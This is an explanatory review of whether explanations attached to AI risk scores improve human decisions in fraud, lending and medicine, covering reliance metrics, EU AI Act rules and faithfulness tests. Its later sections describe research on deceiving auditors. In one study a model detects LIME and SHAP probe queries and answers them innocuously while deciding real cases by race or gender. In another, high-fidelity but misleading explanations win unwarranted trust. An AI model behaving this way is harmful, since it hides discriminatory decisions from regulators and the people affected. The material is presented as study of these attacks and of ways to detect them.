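# Do explanations attached to AI risk scores improve or distort human investigators' decisions?

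## What an explained risk score is and how its effect is judged

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is in one case, such as a payment being fraudulent, a borrower defaulting or a patient deteriorating. Banks, lenders and hospitals often show the score to a reviewer, such as a fraud analyst, loan officer, nurse or doctor, who then decides the case. Many systems now also show reasons for the score, and the field that develops methods for producing them is called explainable AI. The reasons are meant to help reviewers see when to follow the score and when to set it aside. Experiments can test whether they do, but the results depend a good deal on what the experimenter compares and measures.

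### One payment on an analyst's screen

In an invented case, someone uses a Lisbon customer's card at 2:14 on a Tuesday morning to buy a €412 tablet from an online shop. The bank's model gives the payment a risk score of 0.62. The bank automatically approves payments that score below 0.30 and blocks those above 0.85. Scores in between form the review band, where the model's score is too uncertain to settle the decision, so this payment goes to an analyst.

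The analyst sees the case data (amount, shop, delivery address, the customer's recent purchases), then the score, then a list of reasons:

| Input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Starting point: average for all payments | 0.04 |
| Device never seen before on this account | +0.27 |
| New delivery address | +0.19 |
| Amount four times the customer's average | +0.16 |
| Time of night | +0.05 |
| Customer for nine years | −0.09 |
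| **Score** | **0.62** |

If the model is well calibrated, about 62 of every 100 payments with this score are fraudulent, so an analyst who blocks them all will also block about 38 legitimate ones. To do better, the analyst has to notice information that the model lacks or weighs badly, such as a note on the account that the customer moved house last week.

### Forms of explanation

The list above is a feature attribution, which names inputs and estimates how much each raised or lowered the score. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, derive these estimates from how the model's output changes when its inputs change.

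A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result. If the tablet had been going to the customer's home address, the score would have been 0.28 and the payment would have gone through without review. That is a bigger drop than the 0.19 in the table, but both figures can be right. If a new address and a new device together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, an attribution splits the extra increase between them, but changing the address removes all of it. An analyst who subtracts one row of the table to estimate a counterfactual score will therefore often get it wrong.

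The bank could also show a similar case, such as a payment from March with nearly the same profile that the cardholder later denied making. If the bank asks the buyer to photograph an identity card and a second model checks the picture for forgery, the explanation would probably be a heat map. This colours the parts of the image that most affected the result, perhaps the edge of the portrait. Doctors see the same kind of overlay on scans.

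A narrative explanation gives the reasons for a score in prose, now usually written by a language model. For the tablet, it might read: "This purchase breaks with the customer's habits and fits an account takeover." This form is the easiest to read. But the fraud model produced only a number, and the language model added the idea of an account takeover.

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read the model itself. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) gives linear and logistic regression, decision trees and rule-based systems as examples. Models too complex to read are usually explained post hoc, using a second model that approximates the first. The resulting explanation can misdescribe how the first model produced its score, even when the score is right.

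### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation can be judged by its faithfulness, its plausibility, or its effect on decisions. Faithfulness is how well it matches what determined the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. Its effect on decisions is whether reviewers decide better with it than without it, which can't be inferred from its faithfulness or plausibility.

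The tablet payment shows that an explanation can be faithful, plausible or useful without being all three. Suppose the score actually depends on the shop, which had a run of fraud last autumn, but the method attributes the score to the new device because new devices and that shop tend to appear together in the bank's data. The list is then unfaithful but still plausible, since any fraud analyst would worry about an unknown device. It might even improve decisions, if unknown devices are a good sign of fraud. Now suppose instead that the model has learned a quirk of its training data, so that amounts ending in 2 score higher, and the list reports this correctly. That explanation is faithful but looks absurd, which makes it useful because it gives the analyst a good reason to discount the score.

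Hildt gives a medical example of how hard faithfulness is to judge by eye. Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia and used LIME to mark the regions that mattered to each network's classifications. Each network classified more than 82% of test scans correctly, but the marked regions overlapped only partly. A doctor looking at a single coloured scan could not tell whether the networks rely on different tissue or whether LIME, which only approximates each network, marked the wrong regions for one or more of them.

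Each property also needs its own kind of test. Researchers can check faithfulness without human reviewers by altering an input that the explanation names and seeing whether the score changes. They can check plausibility by asking people what they think of the explanation. To measure the effect on decisions, they need people to decide real or realistic cases with known outcomes.

### Following and overriding

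Studies of decisions usually turn the score into a recommendation, because a probability of 0.62 can't be right or wrong about a single payment. If the screen shows a recommendation to block the tablet purchase, four results are possible.

| | Reviewer follows and blocks | Reviewer overrides and approves |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right: the payment is fraud** | Correct: fraud stopped | **Underreliance**: fraud goes through |
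| **AI wrong: the payment is honest** | **Overreliance**: honest customer refused | Correct: honest customer served |

Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence, can cause overreliance, but each can occur without the other. An analyst might read the whole file, phone the customer, reach a fraudster who has hijacked the number, and approve the next payment on the AI's advice. That analyst has overrelied without automation bias. An analyst who clicks "block" all day without reading the files shows automation bias but adds nothing to the bottom row as long as the AI is right.

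The most ambitious goal is complementarity, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Suppose analysts working alone get 70% of cases right and the model gets 80%. A joint result of 78% is a clear improvement for the analysts, but the bank would have made fewer errors by letting the model decide. The joint result would have to be above 80% to count as complementarity.

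The table hides one difficulty. A reviewer who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer independently, and then nobody has relied on anything. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance and found that 20 of them dealt with this by asking for two decisions, one before the AI's advice and one after. That makes it possible to compute two rates, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023:

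- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

Suppose that in 40 cases an analyst's first answer is wrong and the AI's is right, and the analyst switches to the AI's answer in 26 of them, a rate of 0.65. In another 20 cases the analyst is right at first and the AI is wrong, and the analyst keeps the right answer in 12, a rate of 0.60. Adding explanations changes the rates to 0.80 and 0.45. The analyst now makes six more correct decisions in the first group and three fewer in the second, so overall accuracy rises. But the analyst has only become more likely to follow the AI, and is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model were wrong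 often enough, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy.

The two-decision method may make people think harder than they would at work, because they must commit to an answer before seeing the score. Fraud analysts normally see the score as soon as they open the case.

### The score-only condition

In a score-only condition, reviewers see the score or recommendation without the reasons. Without this condition, researchers cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the score. For example, analysts might get 70% of cases right unaided, 80% with a score and an explanation, and 81% with the score alone. The score would then account for all of the improvement, and the explanation may have slightly reduced accuracy. Without the score-only group, the 10-point gain could be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

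Hildt describes a machine-learning model in Copenhagen that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers, without giving reasons, when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. The model identified more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster, yet in a randomised trial the dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those who worked without them. This looks like underreliance. Amann and colleagues suggested that explanations could raise compliance, and they may be right. Hildt also mentions poor training, low trust and the model's many false alarms as possible causes, and no study had investigated which of these was responsible. The trial compared alerts with no alerts, so testing Amann and colleagues' suggestion would require comparing alerts with and without explanations.

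The two groups should also have the same facts. If "device never seen before" appears in the explanation but not in the case data, reviewers who get the explanation know something the score-only group does not. Any improvement might then come from the extra fact, which the bank could have added to the case data without an explanation.

### What to measure

Raees and Papangelis found that the accuracy of final decisions was the most commonly reported measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Accuracy gives every error the same weight, even though some errors cost a bank much more than others. Suppose a missed fraud costs €400 and a wrongly refused customer costs €20 in phone calls and goodwill. Across 100 payments, analysts with the score alone make 20 errors, ten of each kind, at a cost of €4,200. With explanations, they miss only four frauds but wrongly refuse 20 customers. Accuracy falls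 from 80% to 76%, but the cost also falls, to €2,000. The same thing can happen in a hospital, where the consequences of a missed emergency and a needless check differ even more.

Explanations also take time to read, though good ones might shorten the search through the file. If an explanation adds 30 seconds to the review of each payment, it adds 50 minutes per hundred payments. An analyst with a queue may have to make up that time by looking less closely at other cases, an effect that won't appear in an experiment without a queue.

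Explanations can also be judged by their effect on reviewers' confidence. Reviewers often report that they understand a system better or trust it more when it gives reasons, and vendors like to quote such ratings. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust and confidence do not necessarily indicate whether people rely on AI appropriately, since someone can trust a system greatly merely because it tends to agree with them. A reviewer who grows more confident without becoming more accurate is worse off, because they are less likely to ask a colleague about a case that needs a second opinion.

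### What EU law expects

The European Union's AI Act sets its main requirements for making AI output interpretable only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not prescribe feature attributions or any other form of explanation. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The text of *Article 14* on the European Commission's site names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the output. Awareness may do little to prevent this bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers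 does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

Article 86 protects a different person, the one affected by the decision. A refused borrower, for instance, may ask the lender to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when a human made the final decision. An explanation that satisfies the borrower may not have helped the loan officer decide.

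The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines are non-binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026). The dates below come from the amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, available in full on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal. The draft treats the three uses most relevant here as follows.

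| Use | Class in the draft | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals, for loans and other essential services | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Detection of financial fraud | Outside the credit-scoring category | No date: the duties do not attach |
| Emergency patient triage | High-risk | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if the system is high-risk under product-safety rules, as some medical devices are |

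A risk score keeps its risk class even when a human reviews it, because the European Commission treats human oversight as a duty that follows from high-risk status. The fraud exception applies when a system's main purpose is to detect fraud, even if a lender later uses the output to judge creditworthiness. The exception does not cover anti-money-laundering tools, but they too fall outside the credit-scoring category unless they also serve to assess creditworthiness.

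As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to anyone. The law firm Cooley (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards, only one of which had been published by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). It is less clear whether Article 86 applies. The Omnibus did not postpone it, so on paper it took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start in December 2027, so borrowers probably cannot use it yet. Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to a private lender's existing scoring model only if the model's design changes significantly, while systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

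None of the three articles covers the analyst with the €412 tablet, now or after 2027. The Act applies to the fraud desk through its provision on staff AI literacy, in force since February 2025. The Omnibus has softened that provision from a duty to ensure competence to a duty to support staff in developing it.

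## Theory: when a reason could help a reviewer

In one sense, the reasons beside the €412 tablet payment contain no new evidence about it. SHAP computes them from the case data and the model, and the analyst already has the case data and the score. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an explanation computed from the same facts and score adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who takes in every fact on the screen, knows how often each combination of facts and scores turns out to be fraud, and always picks the best action.

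Reasons can therefore help only by making up for the limits of real reviewers, who skim files, misjudge odds and get tired. Guo and colleagues describe one reviewer who takes in only a blurred version of the file, and another who judges the risk correctly but doesn't always act on it. Reasons can help the first reviewer if they are easier to use than the raw data.

### How reasons could help

Reasons can expose a wrong input. Suppose the analyst reads "new delivery address, +0.19" and notices that it is the customer's usual address with the flat number typed differently. The analyst now knows that 0.62 is probably too high, and could not have learned this from the score alone.

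Reasons can also direct a busy analyst to the part of the file worth checking. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models a program that shows a person only a few features of each case. A central issue is whether the person accounts for how the program chose those features. If the bank's tool always displays the three most suspicious facts, an analyst who forgets how they were chosen may judge even ordinary payments suspicious.

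Finally, reasons can show that the model lacks information the reviewer has. If nothing in the list reflects last week's house move, the analyst can suspect that the model never received the note about it, and adjust. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked people to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's, even when they had information it lacked. In a second experiment, showing participants which features the algorithm used cut their prediction error by 25%, although they couldn't see how it combined those features.

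A reason can help only if the reviewer brings some knowledge to the case. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) prove in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that, without assumptions about what people know of the task, explanations can improve their understanding of what the model will output but not of when the output is wrong. For example, an analyst who doesn't know how often honest customers change phones can't tell whether a new device is a good reason for suspicion.

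### How reasons could harm

The most serious danger is that an explanation persuades reviewers regardless of whether the AI is right. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models this persuasion as a weight that, on average, inflates belief in the AI's answer equally whether the answer is right or wrong. A persuaded reviewer also checks less, which can be sensible. In the model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the less error workers expect from an AI, the less time they should spend checking it, and below a certain error rate they should stop. Checking less becomes a problem when an explanation lowers the error rate that reviewers expect but not the real one.

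Reasons can also focus an analyst's attention on the factors listed. An analyst who reads about the device, the address and the amount may check those and never open the account notes. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowdworkers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They rated the underlying evidence as the most useful source whether or not they saw an explanation, but they used it less often when they had a prose explanation to read.

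Reasons also take up reviewers' time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), persuasive explanations made decision times longer and more variable without improving average accuracy.

### The net effect on accuracy

How these benefits and harms balance depends on how often the model is right about the cases that reach reviewers. Call that share *a*. Let *g* be the gain in reviewers' accuracy, in percentage points, when the AI is right, and *h* the loss when it is wrong, both measured against the score-only condition. The net effect of the explanations is then:

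*a·g − (1 − a)·h*

Suppose *g* is 6 points and *h* is 12. For 1,000 reviewed payments, the sums come out as follows.

| | *a* = 0.9 | *a* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 payments, 54 more correct decisions | 600 payments, 36 more correct decisions |
| AI wrong | 100 payments, 12 fewer | 400 payments, 48 fewer |
| **Net effect** | **+42, or +4.2 points** | **−12, or −1.2 points** |

The explanations break even when *a·g* equals (1 − *a*)·*h*, which happens at *a* = *h*/(*g* + *h*). Here that is 12/18, or 0.67.

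A bank could easily end up below that line without noticing. If its model is well calibrated and recommends the likelier outcome, the recommendation is right 62% of the time for a payment scored 0.62 and 99% of the time for one scored 0.01. Most payments are easy, like the second. A pilot on a random sample of all payments might therefore show that explanations help, but analysts see only the review band, where *a* is closer to 0.6. The values of *g* and *h* may also differ there, since people may treat advice differently when they know every case is hard.

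Both values also depend on how accurate reviewers are without the AI. Suppose an explanation makes reviewers 20 percentage points more likely to switch to the AI's answer when they disagree with it, whether the AI is right or wrong. If reviewers would get 80% of cases right alone, correct advice can help only with the 20% they would get wrong, so *g* is 20% of 20, or 4 points. Wrong advice can mislead them on the 80% they would get right, so *h* is 16 points and the break-even accuracy is 0.80. For reviewers who would get 50% right alone, *g* and *h* are both 10 points and the break-even accuracy is 0.50.

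This pattern holds whenever reviewers are equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Pure persuasion moves joint accuracy away from the reviewer's and towards the AI's. It therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than the reviewer and harms when the AI is less accurate, but it can never produce complementarity, where the two together are more accurate than either alone. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this as a reason why explanations often seem to work in experiments where the AI outperforms the participants.

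If explanations instead help people catch the AI's errors, *h* is negative, and explanations improve accuracy at any value of *a* as long as *g* isn't negative too. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between losses caused by following an AI too much or too little and losses caused by failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Knowing how often people follow the AI isn't enough to separate the two. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) points out that if an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they override.

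### When errors cost different amounts

To allow for costs, let *G* be the money saved by each correct decision gained and *L* the money lost by each one spoiled. The break-even accuracy then becomes *hL*/(*gG* + *hL*).

Suppose a missed fraud costs the bank twice as much as a wrongly refused customer, and *g* and *h* are still 6 and 12. When the AI recommends blocking a payment, each decision gained stops a fraud and each decision spoiled refuses an honest customer. The gains therefore count double, and the break-even accuracy falls to 12/(12 + 12), or 0.50. When the AI recommends approving, each decision spoiled lets a fraud through, so the losses count double and the break-even accuracy rises to 24/(6 + 24), or 0.80. If the AI is right 60% of the time on both kinds of recommendation, the bank should show reasons for blocking but not for approving, even though either kind of reason lowers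 the reviewer's accuracy by 1.2 points.

With the earlier figures of €400 for a missed fraud and €20 for a refused customer, the two thresholds move to about 0.09 and 0.98. A bank with such unequal costs would hardly need the analyst, because it would save money by blocking any payment with more than about a 5% chance of fraud.

### Checking the answer instead of redoing the work

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation can produce complementarity only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They draw on mathematical puzzles whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. For example, finding a way to colour a large network with three colours so that no two neighbours match may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

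A reviewer who checks every recommendation and redoes the work only when the check fails spends the checking time on every case and the full working time on a share 1 − *a* of them, where *a* is the share the AI gets right. This saves time over redoing every case only if checking takes less than *a* times as long as the full work. If a case takes three minutes from scratch and the AI is right 60% of the time, the check has to take less than 108 seconds.

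A maze meets this condition easily, which is why Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). If the AI reports that there is a way out and draws the route, a person can trace it in seconds and reject it if it crosses a wall. But a bad route doesn't prove that the maze has no exit, and a route to one of three exits does little to show which is nearest.

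When people can check the AI's answers this well, even an inaccurate AI can help them. Fok and Weld imagine an image-sorting task with 1,000 possible answers, in which the AI is right only 10% of the time but its explanations let people see exactly when. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest, reaching 10% + 80% of 90%, or 82%. In the formula, *h* is zero, so the explanations do no harm at any level of AI accuracy.

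The fraud score is much harder to check. The analyst can confirm that the device is new, the address is new and the amount is unusual, and the payment may still be honest. Fok and Weld call this "plausible but wrong". The opposite also happens when an analyst discards a score because the reason looks silly, and lets a real fraud through. An analyst who doesn't discard the score still has to review the payment from scratch, so the explanation has saved no time. But the answer is available at the time of review, because the cardholder knows whether they bought a tablet. A reason that prompts the analyst to call the cardholder could make the score easier to check, even though reading the reason doesn't verify the score.

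Nobody knows yet whether a prognosis is right. A nurse can check that a patient's oxygen reading is real and not caused by a slipped sensor, but no reason the AI gives will let the nurse verify that the patient will deteriorate tonight. Loan defaults pose the same problem. Fok and Weld describe two loan applications with identical details and the same AI recommendation, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who follows the AI both times is right once and "overrelies" once, though nothing in the files could have distinguished the two cases. Some of the overreliance reported in studies of forecasts will be bad luck of this kind.

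Fok and Weld support their account with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and all five showed complementarity. Of the other 24, which include results on fraud, lending and sepsis treatment, 21 did not. In the remaining three, people achieved it with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The split is large, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already public, so the table shows how well their account fits past results and is not an independent test.

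Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must be verifiable to help. A general warning that the model is unreliable does not help an analyst verify anything about the payment under review, but it could prompt the analyst to make better use of the account notes.

The accounts also differ on how much faithfulness matters. Fok and Weld think it matters less than verifiability for a single decision. The maze example supports them, because a valid route proves that there is a way out, however the AI reached its answer. But an analyst looking for a wrong input needs a faithful list, because correcting the address won't help if the score actually came from the shop.

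### What each account predicts

In *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI can be more persuasive when its reasons are hidden, contrary to the usual prediction, especially if the doctor using it is poor at spotting abnormalities. When a doctor disagrees with an AI, the AI may have detected something the doctor missed, or it may be weighing the same facts differently. Without reasons, the doctor can't tell which, and so defers to the AI somewhat. Reasons may show that the AI detected nothing new, which gives the doctor less cause to defer.

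The table sets out how each account expects reasons to change behaviour, compared with the score alone.

| Account | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Strongest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | More following | More following | Convincing reasons, faithful or not |
| Verification | More following | Less following | Answers that are quick to check |
| Reviewer's own knowledge | Little change | Less following | Reviewers who know facts the model lacks |
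| Missed facts or different weighing | Can reduce following | Can reduce following | Reviewers who often miss things |

A further test is to give people meaningless reasons, which should help only if reasons work by persuasion. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME picked out raised accuracy by 10 points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Because the margins of error overlap, much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

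Citations should help a doctor verify advice, since the doctor can look up the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who started out wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time when it carried a supporting citation, and 34% when it didn't. But those who started out right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a supporting citation, against 92% without one. With a gain of 43 points and a loss of 57, citations would improve accuracy overall only if the AI were right in more than 57% of such disagreements. The questions with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. The pattern looks like persuasion, but honest checking could also produce it, since a doctor who opened the source may have found that it did back the wrong advice.

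## Technical tests: whether the stated reasons match the model

Faithfulness is hard to test directly because researchers rarely know the true reasons for a score. A model complex enough to need an explanation is usually too complex to read. Each test therefore checks a property related to faithfulness, and an explanation method can pass one test and fail another.

### How LIME and SHAP produce their numbers

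LIME takes one case and makes many altered copies of it by adding random noise to its features. It runs the risk model on every copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, set it out, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises:

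*L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)*

Here *f* is the risk model, and *L* adds up the squared gaps between *f* and *g* over all the copies, weighted by each copy's closeness, *π*. The last term, *Ω*, is the number of features in the formula, so it penalizes long explanations. The measure of closeness is a rule of thumb.

SHAP instead divides the difference between a case's score and a baseline, usually the average score, among the case's features. It starts with every feature unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's expected output. That amount depends on which features are already known, so SHAP averages it over every possible order. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents this as the only consistent way to credit features so that the credits add up to the score. "Consistent" means that if a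 model changes to rely more on a feature, the feature's credit never falls. With 20 features there are more than two quintillion orders, so SHAP tools need shortcuts. For models built from decision trees, the paper's algorithm computes exact values in a fraction of a second.

### Two features that count only together

Suppose a simple fraud model scores payments from 0 to 100. It gives a payment 70 if it both comes from a new device and goes to a foreign address, and 10 otherwise. SHAP compares a payment that has both features with one that has neither, and splits the 60-point difference equally, so each feature is credited with 30 points.

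| Order of adding features | New device adds | Foreign address adds |
|---|---|---|
| Device, then address | 0 | 60 |
| Address, then device | 60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** |

The analyst sees a starting point of 10, then "new device, +30" and "foreign address, +30", and will probably read each row as what that feature adds by itself. If the analyst then finds that the address is a mistyped domestic one, they will subtract 30 and expect a score of 40, but the model would give 10. At a bank that approves everything below 30, the analyst would investigate a payment that the model would have let through. After enough of these lists, the analyst may also treat a new device on other payments as a warning sign in itself, although in this model it has no effect without a foreign address.

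SHAP's equal split is a sensible way to divide 60 points between two features that were both necessary. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 crowdworkers a model of the same form, in which fever and cough together raise someone's disease risk from an average of 20 to 80. When asked to divide the credit, the crowdworkers most often chose an equal split. Unlike the analyst, however, they could see the model's rule.

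Lundberg and colleagues also offer a remedy, SHAP interaction values, which separate what a feature adds by itself from what it adds in combination with another. For this payment, each feature would get 0 by itself and the pair would get 60. But this makes explanations longer, because a model with 20 features has 190 pairs.

The split also depends on the baseline. Suppose SHAP starts from the average payment instead. Half of all payments go to foreign addresses, and one in ten comes from a new device, regardless of the address. The average score is then 13, and SHAP assigns 40.5 points to the device and 16.5 to the address. The model treats the two features identically, so the device gets more points only because new devices are rarer than foreign addresses.

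LIME can give yet another set of numbers. Suppose it switches the two features on and off, and weights a copy of the payment with one feature changed half as much as the original and a copy with both changed a quarter as much. Its best-fitting formula then gives each feature 40 points, or 80 in total, although the score rose by only 60. LIME's figures describe how the score responds to changes near this payment, and they don't have to add up to the total rise.

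### Testing without knowing the true reasons

Researchers have several ways to test an explanation, and each leaves a gap.

| Test | What researchers do | Why a pass isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Blank out the top-ranked features and see how far the score moves | The altered case may be unlike any real one, and the model may be reacting to that |
| Retraining | Train the model again without those features and see how much accuracy it loses | The retrained model is a different model |
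| Stability | Change the case slightly, so that the score stays the same, and compare the explanations | A method that gave every case the same list would pass |
| Agreement | Explain one score with several methods | The methods may share a flaw |
| Known reasons | Build a model whose reasons they know, and see whether the explanation reports them | The method may do worse on models built for real use |

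In the fraud example, deleting either feature lowers the score by 60 points, but SHAP credits each with 30. SHAP would pass a deletion test that checks only whether its top-ranked features affect the score, but it would fail one that checks whether the score drops by the amount credited.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports a more demanding test, on 116 features inside a language model. The researchers changed the strength of each feature and compared the effect with SHAP's value for it. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 to 0.28. Its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down showed no significant correlation. The weights of a simple linear model did predict direction, with a correlation of 0.41. Features inside a language model are very different from the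 columns in a bank's data, so SHAP could do much better on a fraud score. But the result shows that credits can add up correctly and still poorly predict what happens when someone changes a feature.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the top features, their order or their direction differed, but not when only the numbers did, because they thought the numbers weren't comparable. One had seen two explanations for the same loan, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusal and one in which it counted against refusal.

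The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on several kinds of model. Their data included COMPAS, which has records on American defendants and their risk of reoffending, and German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods agreed better on which features belonged in the top five, but COMPAS has only seven features, and two random top-five lists would share 3.6 features on average.

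Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, which has 20 features, and was at least as bad for neural networks as for logistic regression. This is a problem for banks because complex models with many inputs are the ones that most need explaining. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, with a correlation of 0.90, but two methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

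These results don't show that either method is wrong. LIME's 40 and SHAP's 30 in the fraud example are both correct, because the two methods measure slightly different things. But the reviewer never learns what the list measures, and normally sees only one method's list, so the disagreement stays hidden. The people who choose the method may not have a good reason for their choice either. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of the responses the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

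*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the risk model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This could help if the training produces a model that is easier to describe. It could also remove disagreement that would have been a useful warning, since two methods can agree on a wrong explanation.

### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues showed that someone who controls a model can also control its explanations. Many of the altered copies that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't resemble any real case. A copy of a bank customer's record might describe a 19-year-old who has held an account for 30 years. They trained a detector to recognise such copies and combined it with two classifiers. Real cases went to a biased classifier that decided purely on race or gender, and altered copies went to a harmless one that used an unrelated feature. The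 people in the data therefore got biased decisions, while the explanations from LIME and SHAP were based mostly on the harmless classifier.

The table shows how often the attack moved the top place in the explanation from race or gender to a single decoy.

| Data | Hidden feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 American communities) | Race | 100% | 100% |
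| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% |

For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy's went from zero to 0.42. The attack was less effective against SHAP. Even with two decoys instead of one, it removed race from the top of SHAP's ranking in only 67% of COMPAS cases. The disguise against SHAP also changed some of the classifier's real decisions, which matched those of the original biased classifier on 75% to 91% of test cases, depending on the data. With the disguise against LIME, the decisions matched on all test cases.

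Slack and colleagues had in mind a company trying to deceive customers or regulators. A bank has little reason to deceive its own fraud analysts, so the experiment doesn't show how often the lists on their screens are wrong. It does prove that a biased model can produce a list of harmless-looking reasons. It also suggests that explanations can mislead even when nobody intends them to, because they depend partly on how the model scores customers who could not exist, and the model never had to learn to score those customers sensibly.

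Later work has made the disguise easier to detect. A disguised model has to treat altered copies differently from the real cases they resemble. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2022) use this by comparing the model's output for each query with its outputs for the most similar real cases and flagging any that don't fit. They report that the method detects the attack and reveals the hidden features for both LIME and SHAP, though the auditor needs an independent sample of real cases.

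In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME and SHAP values together. The combination exposed the bias when tested against a wider range of detectors than either method did alone. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because those detectors were designed to defeat LIME or SHAP and nobody had yet built one to defeat the combination.

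### Misleading people without touching the model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, kept the model fixed and changed only the explanation. They asked 47 law students which facts about a defendant a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use prior jail time and prior failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a bail model that used race and gender and ignored both parts of the defendant's record. They wrote it as a set of readable rules, so they knew its true reasons and could show them to people.

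Next they generated three explanations of the model, also as sets of rules. All three had high fidelity, meaning their rules gave the same answer as the model for 97% to 99% of defendants. Fidelity is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. If two features always occur together, a rule that uses one will match a model that uses the other every time. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can therefore have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature.

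Forty-one of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations, and were asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the defendant's record | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 70% |
| Explanation with the defendant's record only | 88% |

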